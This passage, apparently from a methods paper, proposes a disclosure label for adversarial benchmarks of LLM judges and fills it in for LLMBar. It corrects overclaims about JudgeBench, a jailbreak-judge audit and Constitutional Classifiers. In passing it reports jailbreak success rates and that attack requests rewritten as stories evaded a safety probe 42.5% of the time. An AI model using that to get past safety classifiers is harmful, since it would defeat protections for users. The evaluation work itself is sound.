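A **natural comparison set** (new) should use the same task and labelling standard as the adversarial set, so that the two differ mainly in how their cases were selected. If no such set exists, the label should state this, because readers otherwise tend to treat the adversarial score as the judge's general accuracy.

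The label should also list **judges that can't be compared fairly with others on the dataset** (new), including the models used to filter the examples, the models that wrote the responses (such as GPT-4o on JudgeBench), and models closely related to either.

The **date for renewal** (new) is when readers should stop relying on the set. GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the gold label on only 7% of JudgeBench's original pairs, and people who re-examined the disputed pairs could not settle most of them. Builders could set a date in advance and renew the set sooner if the best judges disagree with the labels no more often than careful people do.

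### The label filled in for LLMBar

The entries below describe LLMBar's ADVERSARIAL set. The figures after ± are 95% intervals in percentage points.

| Field | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intended claim | STARD, Fiedler | Some judges resist these misleading responses better than others. The score does not estimate accuracy in ordinary use. |
| Origin of cases | STARD | 319 pairs from four methods: Neighbor 134, GPTInst 92, GPTOut 47, Manual 46 |
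| Selection rule and number discarded | STARD | Pairs dropped if more than four of eight ChatGPT verdicts were right. Researchers then checked and edited the rest. Number discarded: for the builders to fill in |
| Filter models, with dates | New | Four judges based on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), 2023. Exact version: for the builders to fill in |
| Gold labels and agreement | STARD, extended | Set by the researchers. Two experts who had not helped build the set agreed on 57 of 60 sampled pairs (95%, interval 86% to 98%) |
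| Class balance | STARD | One better response in every pair, shown once in each position |
| Chance level | New | 50%, averaged over both orders. Always picking the first response also scores 50% |
| Results by stratum | STARD, Fiedler | GPT-4 with the plain prompt: Neighbor 64.2% ± 8, GPTInst 76.6% ± 9, GPTOut 76.6% ± 12, Manual 75.0% ± 13. Mean of the four: 73.1% ± 5 |
| Natural comparison set | New | NATURAL, 100 edited pairs with a clear answer: 93.5% ± 5 for the same judge |
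| Judges whose comparison is unfair | New | ChatGPT and judges built on it. GPT-4 needs caution on GPTOut, where it wrote the misleading responses |
| Date for renewal | New | Overdue, because the filter judges date from 2023 |

Most of these entries restate what Zeng and colleagues reported, so the label would have taken them little extra work. The intervals are the most useful addition because they show that GPTOut and Manual are too small to separate two judges unless their accuracies differ by a very large amount. The label also puts 73.1% next to 93.5%, which makes it hard to mistake the first number for GPT-4's general accuracy.

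The share of ordinary use that is adversarial depends on the application. The dataset's label doesn't include this share, so a developer has to estimate it from the product's own traffic.

### Three overclaims rewritten

A dataset's label is useful only if the claims people make from the dataset agree with it. The left column of this table lists tempting ways to summarize real results.

| Overclaim | Claim the data support |
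|---|---|
| AI judges are no better than chance. (JudgeBench) | On 350 pairs of right and wrong answers that GPT-4o had written to hard questions, GPT-4o picked the right answer in both orders 56.6% of the time. Guessing separately in each order would score 25%. |
| Judges get about half of all jailbreak outputs wrong. (*A Coin Flip for Safety*) | On 2,746 outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, half of them harmful, three of the four judges matched human labels 51%, 54% and 59% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT had cleared. |
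| The classifiers stop 95% of jailbreaks. (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | With the classifiers, the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attack prompts fell from 86% to 4.4%. In a public test of one version, four of 339 participants still got answers to all eight forbidden questions. |

The first overclaim extends a result about hard questions to judging in general and compares the score with the wrong chance level. The second uses the right chance level but leaves out the filter. Describing the cases as "challenging" would not fix this, because readers still would not know that the easy outputs are missing.

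The third makes a system look better than the evidence allows, because it omits that attackers can invent methods the test didn't include and can reuse one that works. Builders of safety products have an interest in high scores on attacks, so their datasets need labels as much as their critics' datasets do.

The supported claims are too long for a headline, but they can be shortened and stay accurate. "GPT-4o struggles to judge its own answers to hard questions" is about as short as the first overclaim. The audit's headline could be "Four judges can't reliably recognize StrongREJECT's false alarms", and the classifiers' could be "Classifiers stop about 95% of attacks in a synthetic test". All three name the kind of case involved, which is the most important detail to keep when space is short.

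### Costs and objections

Most of the label takes little work to fill in if the builders keep records as they go, but reconstructing the number of discarded cases a year later may be impossible. The natural comparison set takes the most work. About 400 natural cases are enough to measure an accuracy near 90% to within 3 percentage points either way. If two people label each case and spend two minutes on it, labelling takes about 27 hours in total, plus the time for settling disagreements. Cases that need a chemist or a lawyer will cost far more. A builder who can't do this can leave the set out and say so, which takes almost no work and still prevents the worst misreading.

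Disclosure can also help attackers. If a label reported that the Google DeepMind probe missed 42.5% of attack requests rewritten as stories, attackers would know what to try first. This is less of a concern for public judges, which anyone can test privately, than for a classifier that guards a product. The company that runs such a classifier could publish the number of strata, their sizes and the range of scores, and name the weak strata only to outside evaluators until it has fixed them. The selection rule, the chance level and the list of unfair comparisons reveal little that an attacker could use, so security is a poor reason to omit them. A builder can also release a full label while keeping the cases themselves private.

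The most serious objection is that few people will read the label. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* examined 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care, and only five mentioned following STARD. Similarly, some papers cited scores on the adversarial benchmark ANLI without mentioning how its cases were chosen, even though its name is short for Adversarial NLI.

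The most important fields should therefore appear next to the score. A results table can use the column heading "LLMBar ADVERSARIAL, mean of four subsets (chance 50%)" instead of "LLMBar", and evaluation software can print the chance level and the natural score with every adversarial score. Conferences could require a flow diagram of the kind that became nearly universal at *Radiology*, since reviewers can quickly see whether it is missing.

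A short reporting form would probably work better than a long one. Even when a checklist was mandatory, the typical *Radiology* study left out about a third of the items. If dataset builders will fill in only three fields, the selection rule, the chance level and the natural comparison set would prevent the largest errors.

We do not yet know whether the label changes what readers believe, but an experiment could test this. Researchers could show two groups the same abstract about an adversarial test, include the label for only one group, and ask both to estimate how often the judge would be right in ordinary use. If the estimates were the same, the label would need a different design.
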